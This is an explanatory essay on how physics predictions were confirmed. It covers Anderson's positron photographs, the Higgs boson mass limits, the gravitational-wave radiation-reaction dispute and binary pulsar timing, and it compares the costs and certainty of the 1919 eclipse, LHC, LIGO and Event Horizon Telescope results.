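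Anderson remembered adding the plate to tell upward electrons from downward positives. But Leone and Robotti (2012), in *An uninvited guest*, found that in his June 1932 paper he gave its purpose as studying how cosmic rays scatter in lead. He had planned to tell the two kinds of particle apart by measuring how strongly they ionised the gas. If the paper is more reliable than his memory, even the plate that revealed the positron was there for another reason.

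Anderson took the decisive photograph on 2 August 1932. The track's radius was about 14 centimetres below a lead plate and 5 centimetres above it, so the particle had lost energy in the lead while moving upwards, and the direction of the bend showed that its charge was positive. In *The Positive Electron*, his full report of 1933, Anderson explains why it could not be a proton. A proton that curved so sharply would have an energy of only 300,000 electronvolts and would stop after about 5 millimetres of air, but this track continued for more than 5 centimetres. He dismissed the possibility that two electrons had left tracks that happened to line up, because such a track appeared only once in about 500 exposures. An electron moving downwards would have had to gain 40 million electronvolts inside the lead.

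By then he had found 15 such particles in 1,300 photographs. He put their charge at less than twice the proton's and their mass at less than twenty times the electron's. These limits are compatible with Dirac's particle but too loose to confirm that the particles have the same mass as the electron. Other experimenters established that later.

Neither Anderson's first announcement nor the full report refers to Dirac's prediction, according to *Antinuclei in Heavy-Ion Collisions* (2018). Anderson supposed that cosmic rays knocked positrons out of atomic nuclei. He later called the discovery "wholly accidental" and said that Dirac's theory, which he knew about, had played no part in it. Oppenheimer recalled in 1963 that he had talked to Anderson about the theory before the discovery but had not encouraged him to think a search was worthwhile.

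Positrons had already turned up in other laboratories. In 1930 Chung-Yao Chao, also at Caltech, scattered gamma rays from aluminium and lead. Aluminium behaved as Klein and Nishina's formula predicted, but lead gave off additional rays, which Chao concluded in *Scattering of hard γ-rays* (1930) must come from the nuclei. Physicists later traced the anomaly to gamma rays turning into electron-positron pairs (*A brief review of antimatter production*, 2013). In April 1932 Irène Curie and Frédéric Joliot in Paris photographed tracks that curved the wrong way for electrons leaving their radioactive source, and took them for electrons travelling towards it. They asked Niels Bohr, who suggested that electrons were scattering in the chamber walls.

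Patrick Blackett and Giuseppe Occhialini in Cambridge collected many more examples with a cloud chamber that took a photograph only when a particle passed through it. In February 1933 they identified the particle as Dirac's anti-electron and used his theory to explain why positrons disappear so quickly. Leone and Robotti conclude that none of the three teams had been looking for a positive electron, and that someone was bound to find one with such apparatus.

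Anderson thought the prediction could have made the discovery quicker. Jarlskog (2015), in *Supersymmetry*, quotes his remark that someone working from Dirac's theory could have found the positron "in a single afternoon" by aiming gamma rays at matter. This is plausible, since the gamma rays in Chao's experiment had about two and a half times the energy needed to make an electron-positron pair. Anderson thought nobody tried because the theory contained so many strange ideas, such as negative energy and infinite charge density, and because no other observation seemed to require positive electrons.

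The photographs did not convince everyone. In the spring of 1933 Pauli told Dirac that he would not believe in holes even if the anti-electron existed, and Bohr dismissed the Cambridge pictures as "pathological photographs". Cretu argues that both men had reasons beyond stubbornness. Bohr was more concerned with radioactive decay, which he thought might even violate the conservation of energy, and which the positron did not help explain. Pauli objected that Dirac's equation treats positive and negative charge alike, but ordinary matter contains light electrons and heavy protons. According to AIP's *A look at the (relatively) rapid acceptance of antimatter* (2026), most resistance ended by the end of 1933, after experimenters had learned to make positrons with radioactive sources and theorists had shown that the results agreed with Dirac's theory.

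Feynman said that Dirac "really predicted the positron", and that seems right. But the prediction saved almost no experimental work, because the people who could have used it did not trust it.

### A force with a very short range

The Higgs boson began with a problem about the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. In quantum theory, particles carry forces from one place to another, and a force carried by a particle of mass M reaches only about ħ/(Mc), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. The photon has no mass, so the electric force has unlimited range. The weak force reaches only about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ metres, less than a hundredth of the width of a proton. Its carrier, the W boson, must then have a mass of about 80 GeV. (A GeV is a billion electronvolts, and a proton's mass is 0.94 GeV.)

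Writing this mass directly into the equations breaks gauge symmetry, the feature that makes the quantum theory of electromagnetism work. Gauge symmetry is the freedom to change the mathematical description at every point without affecting any measurable result. The mass also gives the force carrier a third polarisation, along its direction of motion, in addition to the two that a photon has. The contribution of this third polarisation grows with energy. Without the symmetry, the growing terms no longer cancel, and each more accurate calculation produces new infinite quantities. Physicists can absorb such infinities into measured constants, but here they would need an unlimited number of constants, and the theory would lose most of its predictive power.

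The way out was to keep the equations symmetrical and let empty space break the symmetry. Suppose that space contains a field φ whose energy is

V = −½μ²φ² + ¼λφ⁴

with μ and λ positive. The energy is lowest not at φ = 0 but at φ = v, where v = μ/√λ. The field therefore has the value v everywhere, even in empty space, and particles that interact with it acquire mass. This had a parallel in the laboratory. Inside a superconductor a magnetic field dies away over a short distance, as if the photon had mass, and the physicist Philip Anderson suggested in 1963 that particle theorists could learn from the example.

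They had hesitated because a theorem by Jeffrey Goldstone seemed to show that every such theory contains massless particles, which nobody had observed. In 1964 three groups found that the theorem does not apply to gauge theories: François Englert and Robert Brout; Higgs; and Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble. In gauge theories, the massless particles become the third polarisations of the force carriers. Higgs drew attention to the massive particle that remains, which is a ripple in the field itself.

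None of these papers contained a realistic theory of the weak force. Steven Weinberg and Abdus Salam independently supplied one, Weinberg in 1967. He combined the mechanism with a scheme by Sheldon Glashow in which the weak and electromagnetic forces share four carriers: the photon, two electrically charged W bosons and a neutral Z boson. Weinberg's field has four components. Three give the two Ws and the Z their extra polarisations, and the fourth is the Higgs boson. He showed that the W must be heavier than about 40 GeV and the Z heavier than about 80 GeV. Few physicists paid attention until 1971, when Gerard 't Hooft proved that the infinities in such theories are manageable.

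Theorists proposed the Z and Higgs bosons without an experimental anomaly to explain. Enrico Fermi's theory of the weak force, from the 1930s, described the known decays well after some revision. Theorists objected to it because it gave nonsensical results at high energies.

### Why something had to appear near 1 TeV

The same kind of nonsense shows why physicists were so confident that a large enough collider would find something. Suppose that W bosons exist but nothing plays the part of the Higgs boson. For two longitudinally polarised W bosons that collide with total energy E, the main term in the scattering is

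a₀ = E²/(16πv²)

where v is about 246 GeV. This value comes from Fermi's constant G_F, which physicists had determined from the rate at which muons, heavy relatives of the electron, decay. The probability of scattering depends on the square of a₀. Since probabilities cannot exceed one, a₀ must not exceed 1, and a stricter version of the rule keeps its real part at or below ½. *The No-Higgs Signal* puts the points where the formula breaks these two limits at 1.8 and 1.2 TeV (a TeV is 1,000 GeV).

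The Higgs boson adds terms that grow at the same rate but with the opposite sign. *Phenomenology of the Basis-Independent CP-Violating Two-Higgs Doublet Model* (2009) describes how the growing terms cancel and leave only a constant. At high energies, a₀ levels off at about (m_H/1.8 TeV)², where m_H is the mass of the Higgs boson. For a mass of 125 GeV, this is about 0.005, well below either limit.

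The cancellation comes too late if the boson is very heavy. Benjamin Lee, Chris Quigg and Harry Thacker turned this into an upper limit, which *Beyond the Standard Model in Many Directions* gives as

m_H ≤ √(8π√2 / 3G_F) ≈ 1 TeV

The exact limit depends on which processes a theorist considers and which version of the rule they use. *Physics Potential of the Next Generation Colliders* gives about 700 GeV, and *Strong gauge boson scattering at the LHC* (2009) gives 1.2 TeV.

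The argument did not prove that the Higgs boson exists. Probabilities cannot exceed one, so a calculation that gives a larger value has left something out or used an approximation where it fails. Without a light Higgs boson, the W bosons might begin to interact strongly near 1 TeV, or unknown particles might appear. *Introduction to the Physics of Higgs Bosons* therefore concludes only that without the boson there must be some other new physics below 1.8 TeV. This was still very useful for planning a collider, because physicists would learn something from studying W scattering at these energies whichever possibility was true.

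Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen Ning Yang, and separately three Soviet physicists, had already applied the same argument to Fermi's theory and found an upper limit on the mass of the W boson. *Strong WW scattering at the end of the 90's* notes that their limit was exactly half the later one, which makes it about 0.9 TeV. Both limits were correct, but the W turned out to be eleven times lighter than 0.9 TeV, and the Higgs boson eight times lighter than 1 TeV.

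### Closing in on the mass

The theory fixes how strongly the Higgs boson interacts with other particles once physicists know their masses, but it does not fix the boson's own mass. The formula for the field's energy shows why. A small ripple around φ = v has the mass

m_H = √(2λ) v

Physicists knew v from Fermi's constant, but no measurement had determined λ, which describes how the field acts on itself. At the end of a 1976 study of how the boson might show up, John Ellis, Mary K. Gaillard and Dimitri Nanopoulos apologized to experimenters for having no idea of its mass, and did not encourage large searches.

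Experiments narrowed the possibilities in stages. In 1973 a team at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, fired neutrinos into a large bubble chamber called Gargamelle. Some of the neutrinos knocked particles about and stayed neutrinos, whereas a neutrino that exchanges a W boson turns into a charged particle. These "neutral currents" were what theorists expected from the Z boson. How often they occurred depended on the weak mixing angle θ, a number that the theory left open, and measuring it gave approximate masses for both carriers:

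M_W ≈ 37.3 GeV / sin θ and M_Z = M_W / cos θ

With sin²θ = 0.23, the formulas give masses of 78 GeV for the W and 89 GeV for the Z. CERN converted its largest accelerator into a proton–antiproton collider to look for particles in this range, and in 1983 found the W near 80 GeV and the Z near 91. In this case experimenters did use the theory to decide where to search, but only after an earlier experiment had measured the angle.

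The remaining differences of about 3% come from quantum corrections, the small effects of particles that appear only briefly during a process, including some too heavy for the collider to produce. From 1989 CERN's Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) measured the Z so precisely that physicists could use these corrections to estimate unknown masses. This worked well for the top quark, because its effect grows with the square of its mass. When experiments at Fermilab discovered the top quark in 1995, its mass was close to the estimates. The effect of the Higgs boson grows only with the logarithm of its mass. Going from 100 to 200 GeV changes the results by about as much as going from 400 to 800 GeV, so even very good data left a wide range of possible masses.

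By early 2012 the best fit to the combined data was a mass a little below 100 GeV, with an upper limit of about 150 GeV at 95% confidence. Direct searches at LEP had already ruled out anything below about 114 GeV. Experiments then found the boson at 125 GeV, between those two limits.

Pure theory predicted the Higgs boson's mass less well. *Unanswered Questions in the Electroweak Theory* (2009) reports that the theory could stay consistent up to very high energies if the mass lay between 134 and 180 GeV. The measured mass is just below this range. This does not refute the theory, because the lower limit assumes that empty space is in its lowest possible energy state, and a higher-energy state could last far longer than the present age of the universe. But a physicist who trusted that assumption and searched only above 134 GeV would have missed the boson.

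### What went into each prediction

| | Positron | Higgs boson |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier anomalies | Doubled atomic states, which spin described but did not explain; extra gamma rays from lead, which Dirac's argument did not use | None that called for the particle |
| Consistency problem | Quantum mechanics conflicted with special relativity | Heavy force carriers conflicted with gauge symmetry and led to probabilities above one |
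| What theorists predicted | A particle with the electron's mass and the opposite charge, which annihilates with electrons | A particle whose interactions follow from the masses of other particles; failing that, something else new near 1 TeV |
| What they left to measurement | Whether the particle exists and how to produce it in practice | Whether the simplest version of the mechanism is correct, and the particle's mass |

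Both cases support Hossenfelder's view that theory leads successfully when it starts from a consistency problem, but theorists could predict the positron's mass more precisely than the Higgs boson's. Dirac could state the positron's mass exactly because it equals the electron's, which physicists had already measured. Anyone who believed him could have planned an experiment at once with existing laboratory equipment. Theorists could not get the Higgs boson's mass from a known particle in this way. From their limit of about 1 TeV, experimenters could work out how powerful a machine would be enough, but not whether a much less powerful one would do.

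## Why did physicists dispute for decades whether general relativity predicts gravitational waves?

Einstein described gravitational waves within months of completing his field equations in November 1915. Experts accepted the equations, but in the early 1980s they were still arguing over whether the equations imply that two orbiting stars lose energy by giving off such waves. The equations are hard to solve because gravity itself carries energy, which produces more gravity. Theorists therefore cannot add two solutions to get a third, as they can in electromagnetism, and nobody has found an exact solution for two bodies in orbit.

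### Einstein's formula

Einstein's 1916 paper covered how gravitational waves travel through empty space, and his 1918 paper covered how matter produces them, according to *Long Journey toward the Detection of Gravitational Waves* (2018). He used linearised equations, which treat gravity as a slight disturbance of flat space and ignore the gravity that gravity itself produces. These equations closely resemble those of electromagnetism.

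Electric charges radiate mainly when their dipole moment changes, which is the sum of each charge times its position. The same sum for masses changes at a rate equal to the total momentum. An isolated system cannot change its momentum, so this term produces no waves. The next term is the quadrupole moment, which describes how far the masses depart from a spherical arrangement:

Qᵢⱼ = Σ m(xᵢxⱼ − ⅓r²δᵢⱼ)

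The sum runs over all the masses m. The symbols xᵢ and xⱼ stand for any two of a mass's three coordinates, r is its distance from the centre, and δᵢⱼ is 1 when i and j are the same and 0 otherwise. The quadrupole formula gives the power that the waves carry away, averaged over time:

P = (G/5c⁵) Σ (d³Qᵢⱼ/dt³)²

A star that swells and shrinks but stays spherical has a quadrupole moment of Q = 0 and radiates nothing. Two stars in orbit radiate all the time, though usually very little, because G/c⁵ is tiny. The quadrupole formula gives about 200 watts for the Earth's orbit around the sun. Einstein doubted that anyone would ever detect the waves.

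Einstein had calculated the energy carried by gravitational waves far from the source and assumed that the source loses the same amount. In 1922 the astronomer Arthur Eddington corrected a factor of two in Einstein's formula and pointed out that the linearised theory does not apply to binary stars, because gravity holds them together. He also showed that some of the waves in the theory were artefacts of the coordinates. Their speed depended on the choice of coordinates, so Eddington said they travelled at "the speed of thought".

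### The paper that denied the waves

In 1936 Einstein wrote to the physicist Max Born that gravitational waves do not exist. He and his assistant Nathan Rosen had looked for an exact solution describing plane waves, which have flat, endless fronts. They could not avoid singularities, places where parts of the metric become infinite, and concluded that no such waves were possible. They had mistaken a failure of their coordinates for a physical problem with the waves. *Einstein Versus the Physical Review* (Kennefick 2005) compares this to asking for the longitude of the North Pole, where longitude is undefined.

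The journal's editor sent the manuscript to the cosmologist Howard Percy Robertson, who returned ten pages of comments. Robertson pointed out that the difficulty disappears in cylindrical coordinates. Einstein replied that he had not authorised anyone to show the paper to specialists, said the comments were wrong and withdrew the paper. A second journal accepted it unchanged.

That autumn Robertson went through the argument with Einstein's new assistant, Leopold Infeld, and they found an error. By Infeld's account, Einstein had found one himself the day before he was due to lecture on the proof. Einstein lectured instead on why the proof failed, and said he did not know whether the waves existed. Robertson then showed that the solution described cylindrical waves, with the singularity on the central axis, where a source would be. The paper came out in 1937 with the opposite conclusion. Robertson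 was confirmed as the referee in 2005, from the journal's logbook.

Einstein had made a similar mistake about coordinates in 1913, and again a better argument was enough to correct it. The confusion over plane waves lasted longer. Rosen published a separate proof that they were impossible, and other theorists refuted it only in the 1950s.

### Heat from a passing wave

In 1955 Rosen raised a new doubt when he calculated that the cylindrical waves carry no energy. The energy of a gravitational field is hard to define because someone in free fall feels no gravity. A theorist can therefore choose coordinates in which the field's energy vanishes at any given point. Rosen's measure of energy depended on the coordinates, and it was zero in the ones he used.

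At a conference in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, in January 1957, Felix Pirani described a gravitational wave by the curvature of spacetime, which no change of coordinates can remove, and showed that a passing wave moves neighbouring particles relative to each other. Richard Feynman used this to argue that a wave can produce heat through friction. His version had a stick rubbing against a mass, but *A Brief History of Gravitational Waves* (2016) gives the usual retelling, in which beads slide along a bar. The wave stretches and squeezes the distances between the beads, but forces between the bar's atoms resist changes in its length, so the beads rub against the bar and warm it. The bar is warmer whatever coordinates are used, and the heat can only have come from the wave.

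Hermann Bondi, until then a sceptic, had independently thought of a similar device and published it that year. Rosen changed his mind in 1958. The argument had answered a real question with no new data and almost no calculation. But its scope was narrow. *An Expanded Version of the Remarks by R.P. Feynman* (Feynman, 2011) begins "If gravitational waves can be created they can carry energy", and the beads do not show that orbiting stars create any.

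Bondi recognized that someone waving two weights about must produce gravitational waves, though far too weak to notice. But two stars in orbit are in free fall, and it was not obvious that bodies in free fall radiate. If they do not, there might never be waves strong enough to detect, because gravity is probably the only force that can move very large masses quickly.

### Calculations that disagreed

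To answer Bondi's question, theorists had to work out how a pair of stars is affected by the waves it emits. Many started from Newton's theory and added corrections in powers of v/c, the stars' speed divided by the speed of light. The first corrections are of order (v/c)², but the correction that makes the stars lose energy appears only at order (v/c)⁵. For two neutron stars moving at about a thousandth of the speed of light, that correction is a few parts in 10¹⁵ of the Newtonian force.

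They also had to decide what happens far away. The field equations work equally well backwards in time, so they allow a solution in which incoming waves replace everything the stars send out. Infeld and his student Adrian Scheidegger thought this the most natural choice and concluded that the orbit never decays. Kennefick, in *Controversies in the History of the Radiation Reaction problem in General Relativity*, traces the results that others obtained:

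| Year | Theorists | Result for the source |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | Landau and Lifshitz | Loses energy, as in the quadrupole formula |
| 1947 | Hu | Loses a different amount; after correction of an error, gains energy |
| 1951 | Infeld and Scheidegger | No change |
| 1958 | Trautman | Loses a somewhat different amount |
| 1959–60 | Peres | Gains energy; after correction, agrees with Landau and Lifshitz |
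| 1965 | Smith and Havas | Gains energy |
| 1970 | Chandrasekhar and Esposito | Agrees with the formula |
| 1970 | Burke and Thorne | Agrees with the formula |

By 1970 the better methods were converging, but in 1976 Peter Havas and three other relativists argued that every derivation so far was inadequate. In 1980 Martin Walker and Clifford Will offered an explanation for the disagreements. Theorists calculate the field from the stars' motion, correct the motion for that field, and repeat. Walker and Will argued that calculations with enough rounds recover the formula, and that only a couple with too few had done so, because their errors happened to cancel. Three rounds were needed, according to *A brief history of gravitational wave research* (2016), which also records that Arnold Rosenblum published a disagreeing result in 1981.

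Landau and Lifshitz had the right answer in 1941, so in principle theorists could have ended the dispute decades earlier without any observation. But theorists had no way to tell which calculation to trust. They rarely repeated one another's work, and Kennefick describes a circle in which they judged methods by their results and results by the methods used to get them.

### A pulsar that runs early

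A pulsar is a spinning neutron star, the dense remnant of a larger star, whose radio beam sweeps past the Earth once per turn. In July 1974 Russell Hulse and Joseph Taylor, using the Arecibo radio telescope, found one that turns every 59 milliseconds and orbits an unseen companion every 7.75 hours. Its pulses arrive early when it is on the near side of its orbit and late when on the far side, so astronomers can reconstruct the orbit from the arrival times.

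The point of closest approach moves around the orbit by 4.2 degrees a year, which *Pulsars and Gravity* (2015) contrasts with Mercury's 43 arcseconds a century. The pulsar also runs slow when it is moving fast and deep in its companion's gravity. General relativity relates these two effects to the two unknown masses, and Weisberg and Huang (2016), in *Relativistic Measurements from Timing the Binary Pulsar PSR B1913+16*, obtain 1.438 and 1.390 times the mass of the sun. The quadrupole formula then predicts how fast the orbital period P should change, with nothing left to adjust:

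dP/dt = −(192πG^(5/3)/5c⁵) (2π/P)^(5/3) f(e) m₁m₂/(m₁ + m₂)^(1/3)

f(e) = (1 + 73e²/24 + 37e⁴/96) / (1 − e²)^(7/2)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the masses and e is the eccentricity, 0.617. This makes the factor f(e) about 11.9, so the orbit decays almost twelve times as fast as a circular one with the same period. The orbital period is predicted to change by −2.403 × 10⁻¹² seconds per second. It therefore shortens by only about 76 microseconds a year, as the stars draw 3.5 metres closer, but the effect accumulates. After 30 years the pulsar reaches its closest point about 40 seconds earlier than it would in an unchanging orbit.

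Taylor's group had measured the decay to within about 20% by 1980, and it matched the formula. With data up to 2012, Weisberg and Huang put the ratio of measured to predicted decay at 0.9983 ± 0.0016. This includes a correction for the different accelerations of the sun and the pulsar within the Galaxy, which depends on the pulsar's distance. *A VLBI distance and transverse velocity for PSR B1913+16* (2018) reports a distance less than half the earlier estimate, which changes the ratio to 1.005 (+0.001, −0.003). That is 1.6 standard deviations from the prediction, too little to count against it. More timing of this pulsar no longer helps much, because the uncertainty in its distance limits the test.

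Closer systems give better tests. The Double Pulsar, discovered in 2003, is a pair of pulsars about 2,400 light-years away that orbit each other every 2.45 hours. *Gravity experiments with radio pulsars* (2024) gives a ratio of 0.999963 ± 0.000063 for this system, based on the 16 years of timing in *Strong-field Gravity Tests with the Double Pulsar* (Kramer, Stairs and Manchester, 2021). *Testing Gravity with Binary Pulsars in the SKA Era* (2025) describes this as 25 times more precise than the test by Weisberg and Huang. The second most precise result is 1.00005 ± 0.00091, from *The double neutron star PSR J1946+2052* (2025). The most recent result, from *Improved proper motion and gravity tests with PSR J1913+1102* (2026), is less precise, at 0.996 ± 0.013.

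The timing established that binary stars lose energy at the rate given by Einstein's formula, but not that the formula follows from general relativity. At first the match made that argument more heated, because it would confirm the theory only if the theory implied the formula. More theorists took up the problem, and most of the new derivations supported the formula. The most detailed, by Thibault Damour and his collaborators, remained precise enough to compare with the data as measurements improved. Besides testing the theory, the timing also helped physicists choose between conflicting calculations made from it, and the debate faded during the 1980s.

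### Two black holes on a computer

The quadrupole formula works while two bodies are far apart and moving slowly. In their last orbits before merging, two black holes move at a large fraction of the speed of light through very strong gravity, and the corrections in powers of v/c no longer shrink fast enough to be useful. Theorists must then solve the full field equations numerically, starting from the geometry of space at one moment and computing how it changes from each moment to the next.

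Larry Smarr simulated head-on collisions of black holes in the mid-1970s, but simulations of orbiting black holes kept breaking down. Each black hole contains a singularity, where some quantities in the equations become infinite. The programmer also has to choose coordinates as the simulation runs, and a poor choice can distort the grid until it is useless. Some of the field equations restrict what the geometry can be at any one moment. Small numerical errors violate these restrictions, and the violations can grow until the program crashes. *Black-hole binaries, gravitational waves, and numerical relativity* (2010) reports that one common method dealt with the singularities but required the black holes to stay fixed on the grid, which made orbits hard to simulate.

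Early in 2005 Frans Pretorius simulated a complete merger of two black holes. *Evolution of Binary Black Hole Spacetimes* follows two black holes of equal mass and no spin through one last orbit, the merger and the ringdown, in which the new black hole settles into its final shape. The new black hole's spin was about 70% of the maximum. Pretorius used unusual coordinates and cut the region around each singularity out of the calculation, which is safe because nothing inside a black hole can affect the outside. Groups at the University of Texas at Brownsville and NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center soon succeeded with another method, which lets the black holes move across the grid. *The Final Merger of Black-Hole Binaries* (2010) reports that all three found the same simple burst of waves with a fading oscillation at the end, an agreement between different methods that the quadrupole dispute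 had long lacked.

The breakthrough came from insight into better ways of setting up the problem, which made the computation possible but did not replace it. Each simulation covers only the last orbits of one pair of black holes, so researchers combined the results with approximations for the earlier orbits and built models that quickly give the waveform for any masses and spins within a certain range.

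They used these models to interpret the signal that the LIGO detectors recorded in September 2015. The best-fitting waveforms were for black holes of about 36 and 29 solar masses. Formulas fitted to simulations then gave the merged black hole a mass of about 62 solar masses, so about three solar masses had left as gravitational waves. Without the simulations, physicists could still have seen that a signal had reached both detectors, and estimated the masses roughly from how its frequency rose. But they could not have checked the merger itself against general relativity, because nobody would have known in detail what the theory predicts for it.

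## What did it cost to confirm these predictions?

Astronomers tested the bending of starlight in 1919 with a budget of about a thousand pounds. To find the Higgs boson, physicists needed the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which cost several billion Swiss francs. Two other confirmations fell between these in cost. LIGO, a pair of American detectors, recorded gravitational waves in 2015, and the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT), a worldwide network of radio telescopes, produced the first image of a black hole's shadow in 2019.

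| | 1919 eclipse | LHC | LIGO | EHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction to confirmation | 1915 to 1919 | 1964 to 2012 | 1916 to 2015 | 1917 to 2019 |
| Published cost | £1,100 | 6.5 billion francs to build | $1.4 billion by 2022 | $50–60 million, without the telescopes |
| People | 4 observers | About 5,000 physicists | About 1,500 scientists | 347 authors |
| Measurement | Shift of stars near the sun | Mass and decays of a new particle | Changes in the length of two 4 km arms | Width of a bright ring |
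| Certainty | Good with the best telescope, but long disputed | About five standard deviations in each of two experiments | More than five standard deviations | Ring very secure, its meaning less so |

The prediction that the Event Horizon Telescope tested could date from 1917, when David Hilbert worked out which light rays a black hole captures, or from 2000, when astronomers first proposed looking for a black hole's shadow with linked radio telescopes.

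### What the totals include

*A Determination of the Deflection of Light by the Sun's Gravitational Field* (Dyson, Eddington and Davidson, 1920) records an application for £100 for instruments and £1,000 for the expeditions. The science website Massive Science puts this at roughly £61,400 in today's money. The astronomers also borrowed lenses from Oxford University and the Royal Irish Academy, and the Brazilian government gave them free transport, lodging and labour. The full cost was therefore higher, but still very small by later standards.

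CERN's totals for the LHC differ by about 2 billion Swiss francs, depending on whether they include staff. *The Large Hadron Collider* gives 4,332 million francs for materials alone. An older CERN table adds 2,178 million for staff, for a total of 6,510 million. Both totals include only CERN's share of the detectors. The detectors cost about 1,500 million altogether, so other institutions paid roughly another billion. CERN also avoided digging a new 27-kilometre tunnel by reusing the one from its previous collider.

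Running the LHC cost about 1.1 billion francs a year from 2009 to 2012. Those four years bring CERN's spending up to the discovery to about 11 billion francs. Other published figures are a rounded 4.6 billion francs in CERN's *Cost comparisons*, and 5 billion francs, or $8 billion under American accounting rules, in Discover's *LHC Factoids*. *What is the most expensive thing in the scientist world* (2015), a physicist's answer on the outreach site I'm Scientist, repeats a Forbes estimate of $13.25 billion for finding the Higgs boson, including running costs. This estimate assigns the cost of the whole programme to one particle, although the LHC's experiments study many other things.

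The $1.4 billion figure for LIGO comes from LIGO's *NSF and the Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory* (2022). It covers spending by the US National Science Foundation (NSF) on construction, upgrades, operation and grants to individual scientists, including seven years after the first detection. Advanced LIGO, the upgrade that made the detection possible, cost much less. NSF's *Laser Interferometer Gravitational-Wave Observatory (LIGO)*, from its 2025 budget request, gives $205 million, plus parts and services worth about $40 million from Britain, Germany and Australia.

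*Seeing is believing* (Borenstein, 2019) puts the cost of the Event Horizon Telescope (EHT) at $50–60 million and attributes the figure to NSF. This seems to be the total from several funders. NSF itself spent $28 million over 19 years (*Event Horizon Telescope*, NSF, 2022). The European Research Council gave almost €14 million, or about $16 million (*How Much Did the Black Hole Photo Cost?*, Pacific Standard), and the John Templeton Foundation gave $7.2 million, bringing the total from these three to about $51 million. None of this paid for building the large telescopes, which already existed and had their own budgets. Borenstein counts about 200 scientists and Pacific Standard about 250, but 347 people signed at least one of the six papers (*First Ever Black Hole Image Earns Researchers a $3 Million Prize*, Live Science).

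### The disputed plates of 1919

Einstein's theory predicted that a star at the sun's edge would appear 1.75 arcseconds out of place. The shift would be 0.87 arcseconds if light fell like ordinary matter under Newton's law, and zero if gravity did not affect light. Arthur Eddington and the clockmaker Edwin Cottingham went to the island of Principe, off West Africa, while Charles Davidson and Andrew Crommelin went to Sobral in Brazil. The Astronomer Royal, Frank Dyson, organised the expeditions from England.

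The teams compared photographs of the stars around the eclipsed sun with photographs of the same stars at night. The main difficulty was that the sun's gravity and a slight change in a telescope's magnification both shift the stars outwards in the photographs. Gravity shifts the stars nearest the sun most, while a change in magnification shifts the farthest ones most, so astronomers can separate the two effects if they have enough stars.

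At Principe, clouds left Eddington with two usable plates showing five stars each. He took the magnification from photographs of a different part of the sky and got a shift of 1.61 arcseconds. At Sobral the sky was clear, but the main telescope lost focus, and its plates gave 0.93, close to the Newtonian value. A smaller backup telescope with a 4-inch lens took sharp pictures of seven stars and gave 1.98. Dyson and colleagues relied mainly on this last result and gave little weight to the 0.93.

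They reported errors of 0.12 arcseconds for the 4-inch lens and 0.30 for Principe. These are "probable errors", meaning the actual error has an even chance of being larger. The standard deviations used today are about one and a half times as large. The 4-inch result is about six standard deviations from the Newtonian value and just over one from Einstein's. The Principe result is less than two from the Newtonian value, so it could not have settled the question alone.

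In 1980 the philosophers John Earman and Clark Glymour argued that the British astronomers had no good reason to set the 0.93 aside, and accused Eddington of bias. Later writers turned this into a story of near-fraud. Kennefick (2009), in *Testing relativity from the 1919 eclipse*, uses letters and worksheets to show that Dyson, who was rather sceptical of general relativity, took charge of the Sobral plates. Dyson's team found that the bad plates gave 1.52 instead of 0.93 if they assumed the telescope had blurred without changing its magnification. In 1979 astronomers remeasured the plates with modern equipment and got 1.55 ± 0.34 from the bad plates and 1.90 ± 0.11 from the good ones.

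In *The 1919 eclipse results that verified General Relativity and their later detractors*, Gilmore and Tausch-Pebody (2020) reanalysed all three sets of data and concluded that the original statistics were sound and those of Earman and Glymour were not. The evidence now favours Dyson's decision. But a reader in 1919 had to trust his judgement about a faulty telescope, and Dyson ruled out a hidden error only after astronomers from the Lick Observatory in California measured a deflection of 1.72 ± 0.11 arcseconds at the eclipse of 1922.

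Later eclipse expeditions put in more effort but improved the measurement surprisingly little. *The 1919 measurement of the deflection of light* (Will, 2014) describes a 1973 expedition to Mauritania that used a temperature-controlled telescope and computer analysis. After a dust storm, it measured 0.95 ± 0.11 times Einstein's value, hardly better than the results from half a century earlier. The large improvement came from radio telescopes, which can observe distant sources near the sun without an eclipse. By 2009, radio measurements had confirmed the prediction to within a few parts in ten thousand.

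### A shadow 40 microarcseconds wide

Light that passes too close to a black hole spirals in. For a black hole that doesn't spin, this happens to any ray aimed within √27 GM/c² of the centre, where M is the black hole's mass. A distant observer therefore sees a dark disc twice that wide, about 2.6 times the width of the black hole itself. At a distance D its angular width is

d = 2√27 × GM / (c²D)

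GM/c² is 1.477 kilometres for the sun. The black hole in the galaxy M87 has about 6.5 billion times the sun's mass, so its GM/c² is about 9.6 billion kilometres. It is 16.8 megaparsecs away, or 5.18 × 10²⁰ kilometres. Dividing its GM/c² by this distance gives 1.85 × 10⁻¹¹ radians, or 3.8 microarcseconds (millionths of an arcsecond). Multiplying by 2√27, which is 10.4, gives a shadow about 40 microarcseconds wide.

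A telescope's sharpness depends on the wavelength divided by its width. The EHT observed at 1.3 millimetres with telescopes up to 10,700 kilometres apart, which gives a resolution of about 25 microarcseconds, just fine enough. Eight telescopes at six locations recorded M87 on four nights in April 2017. The network samples only part of the information in an image, so software has to fill in the rest, and different choices in how to do this could produce different pictures. *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. IV* (2019) describes how four teams guarded against this by making images without seeing one another's work. All four found a ring, and the Event Horizon Telescope Collaboration's *First M87 Event Horizon Telescope Results. I* (2019) gives its diameter as 42 ± 3 microarcseconds.

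The ring is slightly wider than the shadow because it consists of light from hot gas around the black hole. Some of this light circles the black hole before escaping and forms a very thin bright line at the shadow's edge. The EHT cannot separate this line from the broader glow of gas outside it, so the brightest part of the blurred ring lies a little further out. The collaboration used tens of thousands of simulated images to find out how much further, and found that the ring should be about 11 times GM/(c²D) wide rather than 10.4, which gives 42 microarcseconds.

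This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the collaboration calculated the mass of 6.5 billion suns from the ring itself. An independent test requires a mass measured before the image, and astronomers had two, which disagreed. The motions of stars near the centre of M87 implied a mass of 6.2 billion suns and a shadow of about 38 microarcseconds, while the motions of gas implied 3.5 billion suns and a shadow of only 21 microarcseconds. The image fits only the first. If the gas measurement had been the only one, general relativity would have appeared to be wrong by almost a factor of two, and most physicists would probably have concluded that the mass was wrong instead.

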